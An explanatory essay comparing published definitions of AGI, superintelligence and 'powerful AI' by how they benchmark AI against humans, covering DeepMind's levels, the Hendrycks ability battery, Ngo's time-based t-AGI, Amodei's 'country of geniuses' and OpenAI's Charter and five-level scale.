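# Defining powerful and transformative AI by comparison with the most capable humans

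## What it means to define AI by comparison with people

Researchers, companies and lawmakers usually describe advanced artificial intelligence (AI) by comparing it with people, for example as "human-level", as outperforming workers at most jobs, or as smarter than the best scientists. The most common label is artificial general intelligence (AGI), which means roughly AI at or above human level across a wide range of tasks. Authors disagree about how high that level is and how wide the range is, so two people who both predict AGI within ten years may be predicting very different machines.

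Anyone who defines AI by comparison with people has to specify four things: which people the AI is compared with (the comparison class), which tasks count, how many of those tasks the AI must be able to do, and how much time, money, tools and human help it gets. Many definitions leave at least one of these open, and the phrase "AI better than humans at most tasks" leaves all four open. Depending on how a reader interprets it, the phrase describes either software that has existed for years or a machine that nobody has built.

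### Origins of the idea

The British mathematician Irving John Good gave an early version of this comparison in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), where he imagined a machine that could "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". In the same passage, which History of Information's *Irving John Good Originates the Concept of the Technological Singularity* reprints, Good argued that designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design better machines. He thought an "intelligence explosion" would follow. The argument depends on setting the bar this high, because the average adult cannot design a computer, and a machine at that level would not set off the explosion by this reasoning.

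*Nanotechnology and International Security*, a 1997 conference paper about arms races by Mark Gubrud of the University of Maryland, uses the phrase "artificial general intelligence". Gubrud meant systems that "rival or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed", can reason with general knowledge, and can be used wherever industry or the military would otherwise need a human mind. His examples include managing a mine, flying an aeroplane and planning a battle. He did not require consciousness. He also set a lower bar than Good, since a system only had to rival "the human brain" rather than the cleverest one. But he thought that a machine that merely reproduced human intelligence would probably "surpass human capability", because it would not get tired, it would have direct access to databases and fast processors, and its owners could copy it without putting each copy through twenty years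 of education.

In Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where’s the Finish Line?*, Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute traces the popularity of the term AGI to computer scientists who felt that their field had narrowed around the turn of the century. They were thinking of projects like Deep Blue, the computer that beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov but could do nothing else. Joanna Bryson, who worked in AI at the time, heard the term as a put-down of everyone with more limited aims.

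In *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (1998) defined a superintelligence as an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field", and counted general wisdom and social skills among the fields. He excluded companies and the scientific community, although they can do things that no individual can, because they are not intellects and are worse than one person at many things. For example, nobody can hold a real-time conversation with the scientific community. His definition therefore compares AI with individual brains, and an AI could outdo every living physicist individually without outdoing physics as an institution.

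### The systems that people now compare with humans

Good, Gubrud and Bostrom wrote about hypothetical machines. Today the systems compared with people are mostly language models, and discussions of them use a few terms from machine learning.

A language model is a large neural network, a program whose behaviour depends on billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters, more than on rules written by a programmer. Developers usually train it in stages. In pretraining, the model repeatedly predicts the next fragment of text in an enormous collection. After each batch, the training procedure adjusts the parameters slightly to make the correct fragments more probable. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks, such as mathematics or programming problems, and receives a score for each attempt. Training makes the behaviour that scored well more likely. Unlike pretraining, this stage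 doesn't need examples to imitate, only a way to grade the results.

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations). *AGI*, a briefing from the AI evaluation group METR, attributes the recent improvement of language models to better algorithms and to "scaling", which means training with more compute, data and parameters.

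An agent is a model that runs on its own in a loop, using tools such as a web browser or a programming environment. It chooses an action, receives the result and chooses the next action, sometimes for hours.

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with an agreed method of scoring. If people attempt the same tasks, their scores give a human baseline. Benchmarks make it possible to compare AI with people, but a score covers only the tasks in the set. As Mitchell warns about professional exams, a machine that passes one cannot necessarily do what a person with the same mark could do in practice.

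### Changing one part at a time

How capable an AI must be to outperform "humans" depends on which humans are meant. Most adults cannot translate a Portuguese contract into Japanese at all, so even a poor translation program beats the median adult. A program that beats working translators has to be far better, and one that beats the best living translator in every pair of languages has to be better still. *The Relativity of AGI* (2026) goes further and calls the class "human" ill-defined, because people differ so much in schooling, culture and access to tools.

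Authors who want a testable definition therefore specify which people to compare AI with. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) proposes a demographically representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education, on the grounds that real-world work draws on abilities that mature late and improve with schooling. Dan Hendrycks and colleagues, in *A Definition of AGI* (2025), compare AI with well-educated individuals and explicitly rule out the combined knowledge of all such individuals.

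Other definitions combine the abilities of different people into one standard. Keep the Future Human's *What are AGI and superintelligence?* reserves "full" AGI for systems at or above the level of top experts in essentially all cognitive tasks, and acknowledges that no human has this kind of intelligence. The best chemist alive is rarely also the best tax lawyer, so a machine that matches the top expert in every field is matching a composite of many people. The essay suggests picturing the ten most capable people one knows of combined into one. It sets the bar for superintelligence higher still, beyond collective human expertise, so a superintelligent system would have to outperform even a large organisation of specialists, which Bostrom's definition did not require.

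The word "tasks" is just as open to interpretation. In 1970 the computer scientist Marvin Minsky predicted machines that would read Shakespeare and tell jokes, but also grease a car and get into a fight. The later "coffee test", often attributed to the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, requires a machine to enter a stranger's home and make a pot of coffee. Robots kept struggling with physical tasks like these while computers did well at complex mathematics, a pattern known as Moravec's paradox. According to Mitchell, common definitions of AGI then dropped physical tasks and came to cover roughly what a person can do at a computer with an internet connection.

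METR explicitly counts only non-physical work, so a machine could meet its definition without being able to wire a house. OpenAI's charter refers to "economically valuable work", which on its face includes roofing and nursing but leaves out anything nobody would pay for.

*AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) sorts published definitions partly by whether they require AI that can do tasks without further learning or AI that can learn to do them. A new employee, for example, may be nearly useless in the first week and excellent after a year. A system that starts with ten thousand skills and never learns another would meet the first kind of definition but not the second.

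The word "most" means more than half, but an author can count tasks, the hours people spend on them, or the wages they earn, and the answers will differ. A high count can also mislead. Suppose that every job consists of twenty tasks and that AI beats people at nineteen of them. The AI then outperforms humans at 95 percent of all tasks, but every job still needs a person. Replacing "most" with "virtually all" or "every" can therefore greatly change how capable the AI must be, because the last few tasks determine whether jobs still need people.

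People have already disagreed about whether a particular model meets such a definition. The commentator Dean Ball claimed that Claude Opus 4.5, then a recent model from Anthropic, was basically AGI, or at least met OpenAI's definition of it. In early 2026, Ajeya Cotra, an AI forecaster who edits the newsletter Planned Obsolescence, applied the same one-sentence definition and thought the model did not meet it.

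Definitions that compare AI with people most often leave out the conditions of the comparison. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), by Katja Grace and colleagues, is a good example of a paper that includes them. It describes a survey that asked AI researchers about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), which arrives when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". "Unaided" excludes a system that needs a person to check its work. "More cheaply" excludes one that drafts a contract as well as a lawyer but costs ten times as much to run. Respondents were also told to ignore tasks where being human is an advantage, such as serving on a jury.

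The comparison also depends on how much time and which tools each side gets. METR's definition includes complex projects that take months, and an AI that outperforms people on every one-hour task could still fail at one of those. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* would give people and machines the same instructions and the same access to external tools. This choice can affect the result, since an accountant is much easier to outperform without a spreadsheet.

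"AI better than humans at most tasks" might mean, on a generous reading, AI that beats the median adult at more than half of all short written exercises, with a person on hand to catch mistakes. *Keep the Future Human* classes models as old as OpenAI's o1 and Claude 3.5, both from 2024, as already performing at about the average human level. A strict reading requires AI that works alone, costs less than a salary and outperforms the best specialist at nearly everything, including surgery and plumbing, on projects that last for months, which no existing AI can do.

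### Capability, deployment and social change

People who agree on a definition can still be forecasting different events. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a study from the research organisation RAND, distinguishes three. The first is when a capability comes to exist in some AI system, probably inside the company that built it. The second is deployment, when the capability is part of widely used products or ways of working. The third is societal transformation, which begins when AI has measurable, large-scale effects on things like productivity, labour markets or national security.

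Sarma and colleagues give the example of a computer scientist who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on jobs until 2045. Both could be right, because a new technology can take decades to affect the economy. After American factories began to adopt electricity, productivity gains across the sector took another two to four decades to appear. Sarma and colleagues think AI may not be so slow, since software spreads over the internet almost at once (ChatGPT reached 100 million users within two months) and a sufficiently capable AI could help with its own deployment. They also consider defining AGI by an input such as training compute. Regulators might find that easier to observe, but the same amount of compute does not always produce the same abilities.

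Which event matters depends on the kind of policy. A dangerous capability can do harm before most people have access to it, so safety measures have to be based on the capability itself, whereas policies on jobs and schools can wait for signs of economic change. In wargames in 2024, participants' policy recommendations varied dramatically with how they defined AGI and how much time they thought they had.

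### How far the wording moves a forecast

Surveys of AI researchers have asked about both high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) and "full automation of labor", and the forecasts differ widely. In the 2023 survey, which Grace and colleagues report, the combined forecast gave a 50 percent chance of HLMI by 2047 and of full automation of labor by 2116, 69 years later. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), which reports an earlier survey of 352 researchers, also found much later dates for full automation, with a 50 percent chance only after 122 years.

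Sarma and colleagues explain the 69-year difference by saying that full automation requires economic deployment as well as capability. But the 2017 survey asked when "machines could be built" to do any occupation better and more cheaply than people, which is a question about feasibility, like the one about HLMI. And since occupations are made of tasks, machines that beat workers at every task should also beat them at every occupation. It is more likely that "every task" and "any occupation" made respondents imagine different things, in which case much of the difference comes from the wording. Both forecasts are also unstable. Between 2022 and 2023, the date for HLMI moved 13 years closer and the date for full automation moved 48 years closer.

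Better definitions would not end disagreement about timelines. Sarma and colleagues report that people with similar training, in the same organisations and with the same data, often reach very different conclusions even when they use the same definition.

But definitions matter more as the expected date gets closer. Cotra writes in Planned Obsolescence that, for someone who expects advanced AI within a few years, a change of definition "can easily double or triple your median forecast". The median is the date by which the forecaster thinks the event is as likely as not to have happened. A stricter definition that adds three years makes little difference to a forecast of forty years, but it more than doubles a forecast of two.

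Cotra's forecasts for the automation of AI research show how the choice of definition changes the expected date. Cotra calls AI "adequate" if research could still make some progress after all the human researchers vanished. AI reaches "parity" when losing the AIs would slow research more than losing the humans would, and "supremacy" when research would go faster without the humans. Writing in 2026, Cotra expected adequacy within a couple of years (and would not have been shocked to learn that it had already happened), parity perhaps a couple of years after that, and supremacy within one more year. Someone could reasonably describe any of the three as AI that can do AI research on its own, but the expected wait would be about two years for adequacy and about five for supremacy.

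## Graded definitions: percentiles, psychological test batteries and time limits

A definition of AGI with a single threshold treats a system that just misses it the same as one that falls far short. Several researchers have therefore turned "human level" into a scale. Some measure how many skilled people a system outperforms, some how many human mental abilities it has, and some how long a task can get before experts do better. The same system can do well on one scale and badly on another.

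### Percentiles of skilled adults

Google DeepMind's scheme, Levels of AGI, rates systems by performance and generality. Performance is how well a system does a task compared with people, and generality is the range of tasks it can do at that standard. Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2024), in *Position: Levels of AGI*, set out five levels above "No AI":

| Level | Standard | Narrow examples | Name for a general system |
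|---|---|---|---|
| 1 Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person | Early rule-based programs | Emerging AGI |
| 2 Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri, Alexa | Competent AGI |
| 3 Expert | At least the 90th percentile | Grammarly, DALL-E 2 | Expert AGI |
| 4 Exceptional | At least the 99th percentile | Deep Blue, AlphaGo | Exceptional AGI |
| 5 Superhuman | Better than all humans | AlphaFold | Artificial superintelligence |

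A narrow system does one clearly defined task or set of tasks. A general system does a wide range of non-physical tasks, including metacognitive ones, which involve managing one's own thinking, such as learning a new skill or knowing when to ask for help. The rating depends only on what a system can do, not on whether it thinks like a person or has been deployed.

A "skilled adult" is an adult who has the skill in question. For English writing, Morris and colleagues would compare a system only with people who are literate and fluent in English. This usually sets a higher bar than a comparison with everyone, because many people lack the skill entirely. Benjamin Todd defends this choice in *Do we already have AGI?*, an essay from early 2026, arguing that employers hire people who specialise in the work rather than people selected at random.

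The scheme is difficult to apply because it needs a comparison population for every task. Suppose a chess program beats 90 percent of the people who know the rules but loses to most tournament players. It is either Expert or below Competent, depending on who counts as skilled. Morris and colleagues don't say how much skill is enough, and they don't always follow their own rule of comparing systems with skilled people. They rate the image generator DALL-E 2 as Expert because its pictures are better than most people can draw, which compares it with people in general rather than with illustrators.

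High percentiles also take large samples to measure. A sample of 100 surgeons includes only about one above the 99th percentile, which is far too few for a reliable estimate. On very easy tasks, such as reading a road sign, nearly everyone gets full marks, so the 50th and 99th percentiles are the same.

A general system's rating is the level it reaches on most tasks. In September 2023, Morris and colleagues judged ChatGPT and its rivals to be Competent at short essays and simple coding but only Emerging at most other tasks, and so Emerging AGI overall. They hesitated to say what share of tasks should count as "most", but expected it to be very high and below 100 percent, since people are also uneven across tasks and still count as generally intelligent. They also left open which tasks to include and whether some, such as learning new skills, should be compulsory. *Defining AI Agents* (2026)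 reports a related criticism by Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, who object that the scheme treats generality as all or nothing and propose five levels of generality instead.

To make up for the missing list, Morris and colleagues propose a "living benchmark" to which testers would keep adding tasks. Testers could show that a system hasn't reached a level by finding tasks that people can typically do and the system can't. If they kept looking and found only odd, specialised failures, Morris and colleagues would accept the system as general for practical purposes. This is a sensible way to refute a claim of AGI, but someone still has to decide how many failures are too many.

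DeepMind's researchers have used different levels for different purposes. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) describes how the company plans to prevent AI from severely harming humanity. It focuses on Exceptional AGI, defined as a system that matches or exceeds the 99th percentile of skilled adults on a wide range of non-physical tasks. (Morris and colleagues originally called this level "Virtuoso" and later renamed it.) Shah and colleagues chose the level as an illustration. Different harms depend on different abilities, so they could not name one level at which all the dangers begin. They thought it plausible that developers would build powerful AI systems by 2030, and left new risks from superintelligence for later work.

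*From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), another DeepMind report, uses "AGI" for a much weaker system, one at the median human level on most cognitive tasks. The report equates this with Competent AGI, but Competent AGI has to match the median *skilled* adult. The median lawyer, for example, is much better at drafting a contract than the median human.

### A test battery for the well-educated adult

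*A Definition of AGI* tests general mental abilities, so it does not need a separate population for each task. It counts an AI as AGI if the AI matches or exceeds a well-educated adult in both its range of mental abilities and its skill at each of them. The list of abilities comes from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory of human intelligence, which psychologists built over more than a century by giving people many different tests and looking for groups of tests on which the same people did well. They used a statistical method, factor analysis, to infer the broad abilities behind these groups and the narrower abilities under each.

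Hendrycks and colleagues give ten broad abilities 10 points each, and 100 points means AGI. They graded two OpenAI models, GPT-4 from 2023 and GPT-5 from 2025:

| Ability | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
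| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27%** | **57%** |

The 10 points for each ability are divided among narrower abilities. For long-term memory retrieval, a model can earn six points for fluency, for example by listing many uses for a pencil, and four for not making up facts. GPT-5 got four points for fluency and none for not making up facts. Tests of long-term memory storage include recalling the name of someone the model "met" the day before, or a grocery list from an earlier conversation. Neither model got any points for storage.

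In August 2026, the *A Definition of AGI* website still listed scores only for GPT-4 and GPT-5, although developers had released several stronger models since GPT-5. In early 2026, Todd expected GPT-5.4, working as an agent, to do better than GPT-5, especially on memory, but doubted that it would reach 100 percent.

Khoja and Hiscott (2025), in *AGI's Last Bottlenecks*, argue that ordinary engineering can close most of the gaps, but that long-term memory storage needs a breakthrough about as large as the one behind the first reasoning models in 2024. Adam Khoja, who helped write the definition, gave a 50 percent chance that a company would publicly release a model scoring above 95 percent by the end of 2028, and an 80 percent chance by the end of 2030. Khoja later wrote that newer models had made the forecast look more secure. The 95 percent threshold is demanding because a model that scores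 above it has lost fewer than five points in total and must therefore have more than half the points for every ability.

Tests that work for people may not measure the same thing in machines. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) raises this objection and adds that no amount of evidence from human test-takers can settle it. For example, a person who can repeat a long list of digits probably also does well on other tests of working memory, which is why psychologists find the digit test informative. A language model has the whole list in its context window (the text it can take in at once), so it may repeat the list perfectly but fail at things a person with the same score could do. Morris and colleagues had also warned that psychological tests might be unsuitable for computers and that researchers should check them first.

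Hendrycks and colleagues offer a partial reply. Their definition specifies tasks instead of a fixed set of questions, so a company can't reach 100 percent just by training its model on the answers. They tell graders to rephrase questions or use similar new ones, and to treat a good score on any one dataset as necessary but not sufficient. They also warn against "capability contortions", in which a strength in one area hides a weakness in another. For example, a model with a very large context window can seem to have long-term memory because its users keep feeding it the record of earlier work, but this takes a lot of computation and stops working for tasks that take weeks. These precautions help against memorised answers and workarounds, but they don't establish that a score means the same for a model as for a person.

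The equal weights are also a choice. Hendrycks and colleagues chose them to reward breadth and call them "one of many possible configurations". They concede that the total can mislead, since a system that scored 90 percent overall but zero on long-term memory storage would have a form of "amnesia". They therefore recommend publishing all ten ability scores along with the total. But the paper also compares a mind to an engine, which its weakest components hold back, and if that comparison is right, adding up the scores is the wrong way to combine them.

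*A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) proposes to combine them differently. If s₁ to s₁₀ are the scores for the ten abilities, each between 0 and 1, their generalised mean is

M(p) = [(s₁ᵖ + s₂ᵖ + … + s₁₀ᵖ) / 10]^(1/p)

When p is 1, the formula gives the ordinary average. As p falls, low scores pull the result down more. At p = 0 the result is the geometric mean (the tenth root of the product of the ten scores), and at p = −1 it is the harmonic mean. GPT-5 scores 58 percent by the ordinary average, one point more than the total above, but 50 percent at p = 0.5, 16 percent by the geometric mean and 0 by the harmonic mean. The paper recommends averaging the results for all values of p from −1 to 1, which gives GPT-5 a score of 24 percent.

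The main evidence for 24 percent is weak. It is closer to GPT-5's results on ARC-AGI-2, a set of visual logic puzzles on which two versions of the model scored about 18 and 10 percent, but the puzzles test a much smaller set of abilities and there's no reason why the two percentages should agree. The 16 percent also depends on how the calculation handled GPT-5's zero for memory storage. A geometric mean that includes a zero is zero, so the calculation must have replaced that score with some tiny positive number, and a different number would have given a different result. Still, the exercise shows that the same ten results can put GPT-5 more than halfway to AGI or very far from it, depending on how they are combined.

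### A profile without a total

DeepMind's 2026 framework, *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, lists ten faculties but does not combine them into a total score. Eight are basic: perception, generation (producing speech, text or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition and executive functions such as planning. The other two, problem solving and social cognition, require several of the basic faculties at once.

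Testers would first give a system a range of tasks for each faculty, using questions its developers have not seen. They would then give the same tasks to a sample of adults with at least a secondary education, work out what percentage of these people the system outperforms on each faculty, and plot the ten results as a profile. A system below the median on even one faculty has a significant weakness and will probably struggle with some real-world tasks. A system at the 99th percentile on all ten can match almost anyone in the sample.

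The 99th percentile here is much easier to reach than the one in Levels of AGI, where Exceptional AGI would have to match the top 1 percent of people who already have the relevant skill. Many millions of people reason better than 99 percent of adults with a secondary education, and some of them may be unremarkable mathematicians.

Hendrycks and colleagues give speed a tenth of the marks. DeepMind's researchers think testers should measure speed, but they don't count it as a faculty, because it depends partly on hardware and network connections. They would also test the whole system, including any built-in tools, rather than the model alone. But if a system can search the internet during a history quiz, the quiz measures its ability to search and not its memory, so they would decide how to handle tools separately for each test.

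*Measuring Progress Toward AGI* criticises earlier attempts, including *A Definition of AGI*, for leaving out parts of human cognition and lacking robust comparisons with people. But its own framework is so far only a plan, and its published profiles are for hypothetical systems. Much of attention, learning, metacognition and social cognition still lacks good tests. Google announced a hackathon on Kaggle, a website for data-science competitions, to develop tests for five of the abilities. The framework also assumes that a weakness in any one faculty causes failures in real work, a hypothesis that its developers accept still needs testing.

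### Time limits

In *Clarifying and predicting AGI* (2023), the AI researcher Richard Ngo grades systems by the length of the tasks they can do. A system is a "t-AGI" if it outperforms most human experts on most cognitive tasks when each expert has time t. A 1-second AGI would have to beat experts at tasks such as recognising objects in pictures and telling whether a sentence is grammatical. One-hour tasks include exams and medical diagnoses, one-day tasks include reviewing scientific papers and developing apps, and one-month tasks include writing an operating system and carrying out plans like founding a company. Ngo thought a 1-year AGI would beat people at basically everything, since people can almost always split longer projects into parts that don't require knowledge of the whole.

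The time limit applies only to the people. An AI can take as long and use as much computing power as it needs, though Ngo expected that an AI able to do a task at all would rarely need more than a negligible share of the world's computing power. Ngo compared AIs with experts because most people have little or no experience of most tasks, so "better than most humans at chess" doesn't mean much.

Ngo grades by time because staying coherent over a long task is hard, even for people. Longer tasks also take a language model further from the examples it learned from, and training on them takes more time and computing power. In 2023 Ngo judged existing systems to be 1-second AGIs and close to 1-minute AGIs. METR later applied a similar idea to particular sets of tasks by measuring time horizons.

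Readers of the post objected that an expert's answer may take a second but depend on years of preparation. One had spent a month or two working out how a new kind of lidar, a laser-based sensor, would behave, and could then immediately list the consequences of changing its design. Ngo replied that the comparison should cover the whole job, so "spend a month doing novel research on lidar" requires a 1-month AGI, and that it isn't fair to ask an AI only about the details that one expert happens to have studied. This seems right, but it means that a task's length has to include the learning it requires, which is often hard to measure.

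The same reader argued that tasks of equal length can differ greatly in difficulty. Summarising a 10,000-page book and doing original research on a sensor might each take a person a month, but AI could be able to do the summary much sooner than the research. Ngo agreed that AI would not master all one-month tasks at once, and claimed only that it would master them closer together than people would otherwise expect.

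Another reader pointed out that it takes more than a year to become a surgeon or learn higher mathematics from scratch. If an AI could practice every existing profession but could not learn a new one, people would still have a role in the economy. Ngo's point about splitting up long projects doesn't fully answer this. A trainee surgeon's fourth year depends on remembering the first three, so nobody could split the training among several people.

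Ngo compares AI with groups by defining a (t,n)-AGI as a system that outperforms any group of n people working together on a task for time t. Ngo's idea of superintelligence is a (1 year, 8 billion)-AGI, which could outperform all of humanity working for a year. Genewein and colleagues similarly define superintelligence as a system that reliably outperforms tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts working on one problem for ten years with 2010 technology. They limit the technology because people with unlimited technology could, in principle, build a superintelligence to solve the problem for them. Their bar amounts to hundreds of thousands of person-years of work, compared with eight billion in Ngo's version.

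### One system under every scheme

Suppose a developer builds a system that is better at mathematics than any living person and performs at the 95th percentile of professionals on most other mental work. But it forgets almost everything it learns within a working day. With notes it writes for itself, it handles month-long projects about as well as an unskilled person.

A hypothetical benchmark of 100 tasks shows how this system would be graded under Levels of AGI. The system is Superhuman at the 10 mathematical tasks and Expert at 75 others, but only Emerging at the 15 that depend on remembering things for weeks. It therefore does 85 tasks at the Expert level or above. If "most tasks" means at least 80 percent, the system is an Expert AGI. If it means at least 90 percent, the system is an Emerging AGI, which is two levels lower and the level of ChatGPT in 2023. Morris and colleagues expect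 the threshold to be a "very high percentage", but that doesn't settle which of these is correct.

Suppose an AI system takes the test battery of Hendrycks and colleagues and scores 10 out of 10 for mathematics, 9 for each of eight other abilities and 1 for long-term memory storage. Its total is 83 percent. If memory storage counted for 30 percent of the total and the other nine abilities shared the rest equally, the system would score 67 percent. With equal weights, the geometric mean of the ten scores would be 73 percent and the harmonic mean 50 percent.

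Under DeepMind's 2026 framework, the system would score below the human median on memory, so its profile would show a significant weakness however well it did on everything else. On Ngo's scale it is a 1-day AGI, because it beats most experts at most tasks that take them up to a day, but not at most tasks that take them a month. Even if it proved a theorem that would take a human mathematician a year, it would still be a 1-day AGI, because mathematics is only one kind of task.

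| Scheme | What determines the grade | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Levels of AGI, "most" = 80% | Share of tasks done at each level | Expert AGI |
| Levels of AGI, "most" = 90% | Share of tasks done at each level | Emerging AGI |
| Test battery of ten abilities | Average score | 83% |
| Profile of ten faculties | Weakest faculty | Significant weakness |
| t-AGI | Length of tasks | 1-day AGI |

Fixing the system's memory would also affect its grade differently under each scheme. Raising memory storage from 1 point to 9 would add only eight points to the battery score. Under Levels of AGI with the 90 percent threshold, the same improvement could move the system up two levels, and on Ngo's scale it could turn a 1-day AGI into a 1-month AGI or better. The battery score is the least useful of these grades for an employer who wants to hand over a month-long project, because the project would fail without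 adequate memory, which barely affects the average.

The system would get the same overall grades if it were merely very good at mathematics instead of better than everyone alive. Mathematics is worth at most 10 points in the battery, and the DeepMind framework has no separate faculty for it. Yet mathematics could be the system's most important ability, for example if someone used it to break encryption. Only the narrow column of Levels of AGI would record this ability, as Superhuman Narrow AI. Morris and colleagues therefore recommend that developers publish the full mix of levels a model reaches on different tasks.

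## How AI companies define their goal

Google DeepMind based its safety planning on Exceptional AGI, one level of a graded scale. Its main competitors use other descriptions of what they expect to build. Anthropic writes about "powerful AI". OpenAI defined AGI in 2018, drew up a five-level scale in 2024, and now aims for an "automated AI researcher". The wording has had practical consequences. Anthropic used its definition to advise the American government, and OpenAI had a contract with Microsoft in which large payments depended on the meaning of "AGI".

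### Powerful AI

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, gave the most detailed of these definitions in *Machines of Loving Grace*, an essay from October 2024. Amodei dislikes the term AGI, which he finds imprecise and loaded with hype. By powerful AI he means a model, probably similar in form to existing language models, that meets all of these requirements:

| Requirement | Standard | Compared with |
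|---|---|---|
| Intelligence | Smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, such as biology, programming, mathematics, engineering and writing | One person |
| Interfaces | Uses everything a remote worker can: text, audio, video, mouse, keyboard and the internet | The best person at each task |
| Autonomy | Does tasks of hours, days or weeks alone, asking for clarification when necessary | One smart employee |
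| Physical tools | Controls existing robots and laboratory equipment through a computer | Nobody |
| Speed | Takes in information and acts 10 to 100 times faster than a human | One person |
| Copies | The hardware that trained the model can run millions of copies | A population |
| Cooperation | Copies work on separate tasks or together | A population |

A Nobel Prize winner is usually an expert in one field and an amateur in the rest, so the intelligence requirement can be read in two ways. On the easier reading, the AI has to beat one laureate across most fields. If the laureate is a chemist, the AI must be superb at chemistry but only has to program better than a chemist. On the harder reading, it has to beat a Nobel-level specialist in each field. Amodei's examples fit the harder reading, since he expects powerful AI to prove unsolved theorems, write extremely good novels and build difficult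 software from scratch. He uses "intelligence" to mean general problem-solving ability and leaves aside whether that is one ability or several.

Most of Amodei's interface requirement lists the equipment the AI can use, but it also says the AI does everything possible through that equipment with "a skill exceeding that of the most capable humans in the world". His examples include directing experiments, ordering materials and making videos. An AI that was a better scientist than any Nobel laureate but edited videos only as well as a good professional would therefore not meet the requirement.

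It is unclear whether the autonomy requirement refers to human or AI working time. Amodei writes of tasks that take "hours, days, or weeks to complete" and compares the AI with an employee, which suggests human working time. But the AI also works 10 to 100 times faster than a person, so it would finish a 40-hour week of human work in between 24 minutes and four hours. If the AI itself had to work for weeks, the task would take a person months or years.

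Amodei doesn't say how well the AI must use physical tools. The AI he describes has no body, so it could run an automated laboratory but be unable to fix a leaking pipe there.

### One genius or a country of them

Amodei sums up the definition as "a country of geniuses in a datacenter". This is a much stronger claim than "smarter than a Nobel Prize winner". In principle, someone could test the Nobel comparison by giving one copy of the model and one laureate the same problems. A country of geniuses also requires millions of copies that work fast and can cooperate, while only about a thousand people have won a Nobel Prize since 1901. A million copies running at ten to a hundred times human speed would do as much thinking as ten million to a hundred million people. Bostrom compared superintelligence with individual brains, but a country of geniuses would compete with whole universities and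 governments.

Whether a model amounts to Amodei's "country of geniuses" depends partly on hardware. Training takes so many chips that the same chips can later run a great many copies of the model, and Amodei based his figure of "millions" on the size of the computing clusters he expected by about 2027. If a company trained a model that outperformed every Nobel laureate but could afford to run only a thousand copies, it would have too few to meet his definition of powerful AI. The same model could meet the definition later, with no gain in intelligence, if cheaper chips let the company run enough copies.

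A million copies may also be less useful than a million laureates. Copies of one model have the same knowledge gaps and tend to make the same mistakes, whereas scientists with different training can correct each other. Amodei suggests training groups of copies for different kinds of work, which would help somewhat. He also accepts that the physical world limits how fast much research can go. Cells grow at a fixed speed, and particle physicists have plenty of theories but too little data to choose between them. He compares this to an air force that has run out of planes and gains little by hiring more pilots.

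Amodei repeated the definition in January 2026 in *The Adolescence of Technology*, an essay about risks, and then went beyond it. He asks the reader to imagine a country of 50 million people, all "much more capable than any Nobel Prize winner, statesman, or technologist", who can take ten cognitive actions for every one that other countries take. The definition requires superiority only in "most relevant fields", and its examples do not include statecraft. He argues that a national security official might call such a country the most serious threat in a century. That argument depends on the country's numbers, speed and political skill, so a single AI scientist of Nobel standard would not support it.

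### OpenAI's Charter and five levels

OpenAI defines AGI in its Charter as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". A system doesn't have to be a genius to meet this standard. AI that never made a discovery might still cover most paid work if it kept accounts, drove lorries, answered customers and wrote routine software better than the people now paid to do so.

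A country of geniuses, however, might not count as AGI under the Charter. If most paid work is physical, AI without a body could cure several diseases and still not outperform people at most paid work. Amodei expects people to keep an advantage in the physical world for a significant time, and thinks the human economy may still make sense for a little while after powerful AI arrives. So either kind of AI could come first, and the two need separate forecasts.

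OpenAI has also promised that if another safety-conscious project with the right values comes close to AGI first, it will stop competing with that project and start helping it. The Charter gives "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years" as a typical trigger. Applying this rule would require a forecast of AGI, and the forecast would depend on which humans and how much work the definition covers, two things the Charter leaves open. OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* uses even looser wording, describing AGI as systems that are generally smarter than humans.

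In July 2024, Bloomberg's *OpenAI scale ranks progress toward 'human-level' problem solving* reported that the company had drawn up five levels to track its progress. Axios' *OpenAI nears "reasoning"-capable AI* (2024) lists them:

1. Chatbots, which can hold a conversation
2. Reasoners, which solve problems at human level
3. Agents, which can take actions
4. Innovators, which can aid in invention
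5. Organizations, which can do the work of an organization

DeepMind's levels measure what share of skilled people a system outperforms, while OpenAI's mostly describe what kind of work a system does, regardless of how well it does it. Only "Reasoners" mentions human level, and "Agents" sets no standard for how well a system must act. "Aid in invention" is also a low bar, since a good search engine does that. The top level compares AI with an organization, much as Amodei's "country of geniuses" compares it with a group of people, but it doesn't specify whether that organization is more like a family bakery or a car manufacturer.

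Fortune (2024) objected that AGI appears nowhere on the list. A reader can't tell whether OpenAI would announce it at level 4, level 5 or some later level. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, more or less conceded this in January 2025 when he told Bloomberg, as the newsletter enlightenedspectator recounts, that AGI had become "a very sloppy term" and that some people would apply it to each of the five levels. The next day he wrote on his blog that OpenAI was confident it knew how to build AGI "as we have traditionally understood it", but he did not say what that understanding was.

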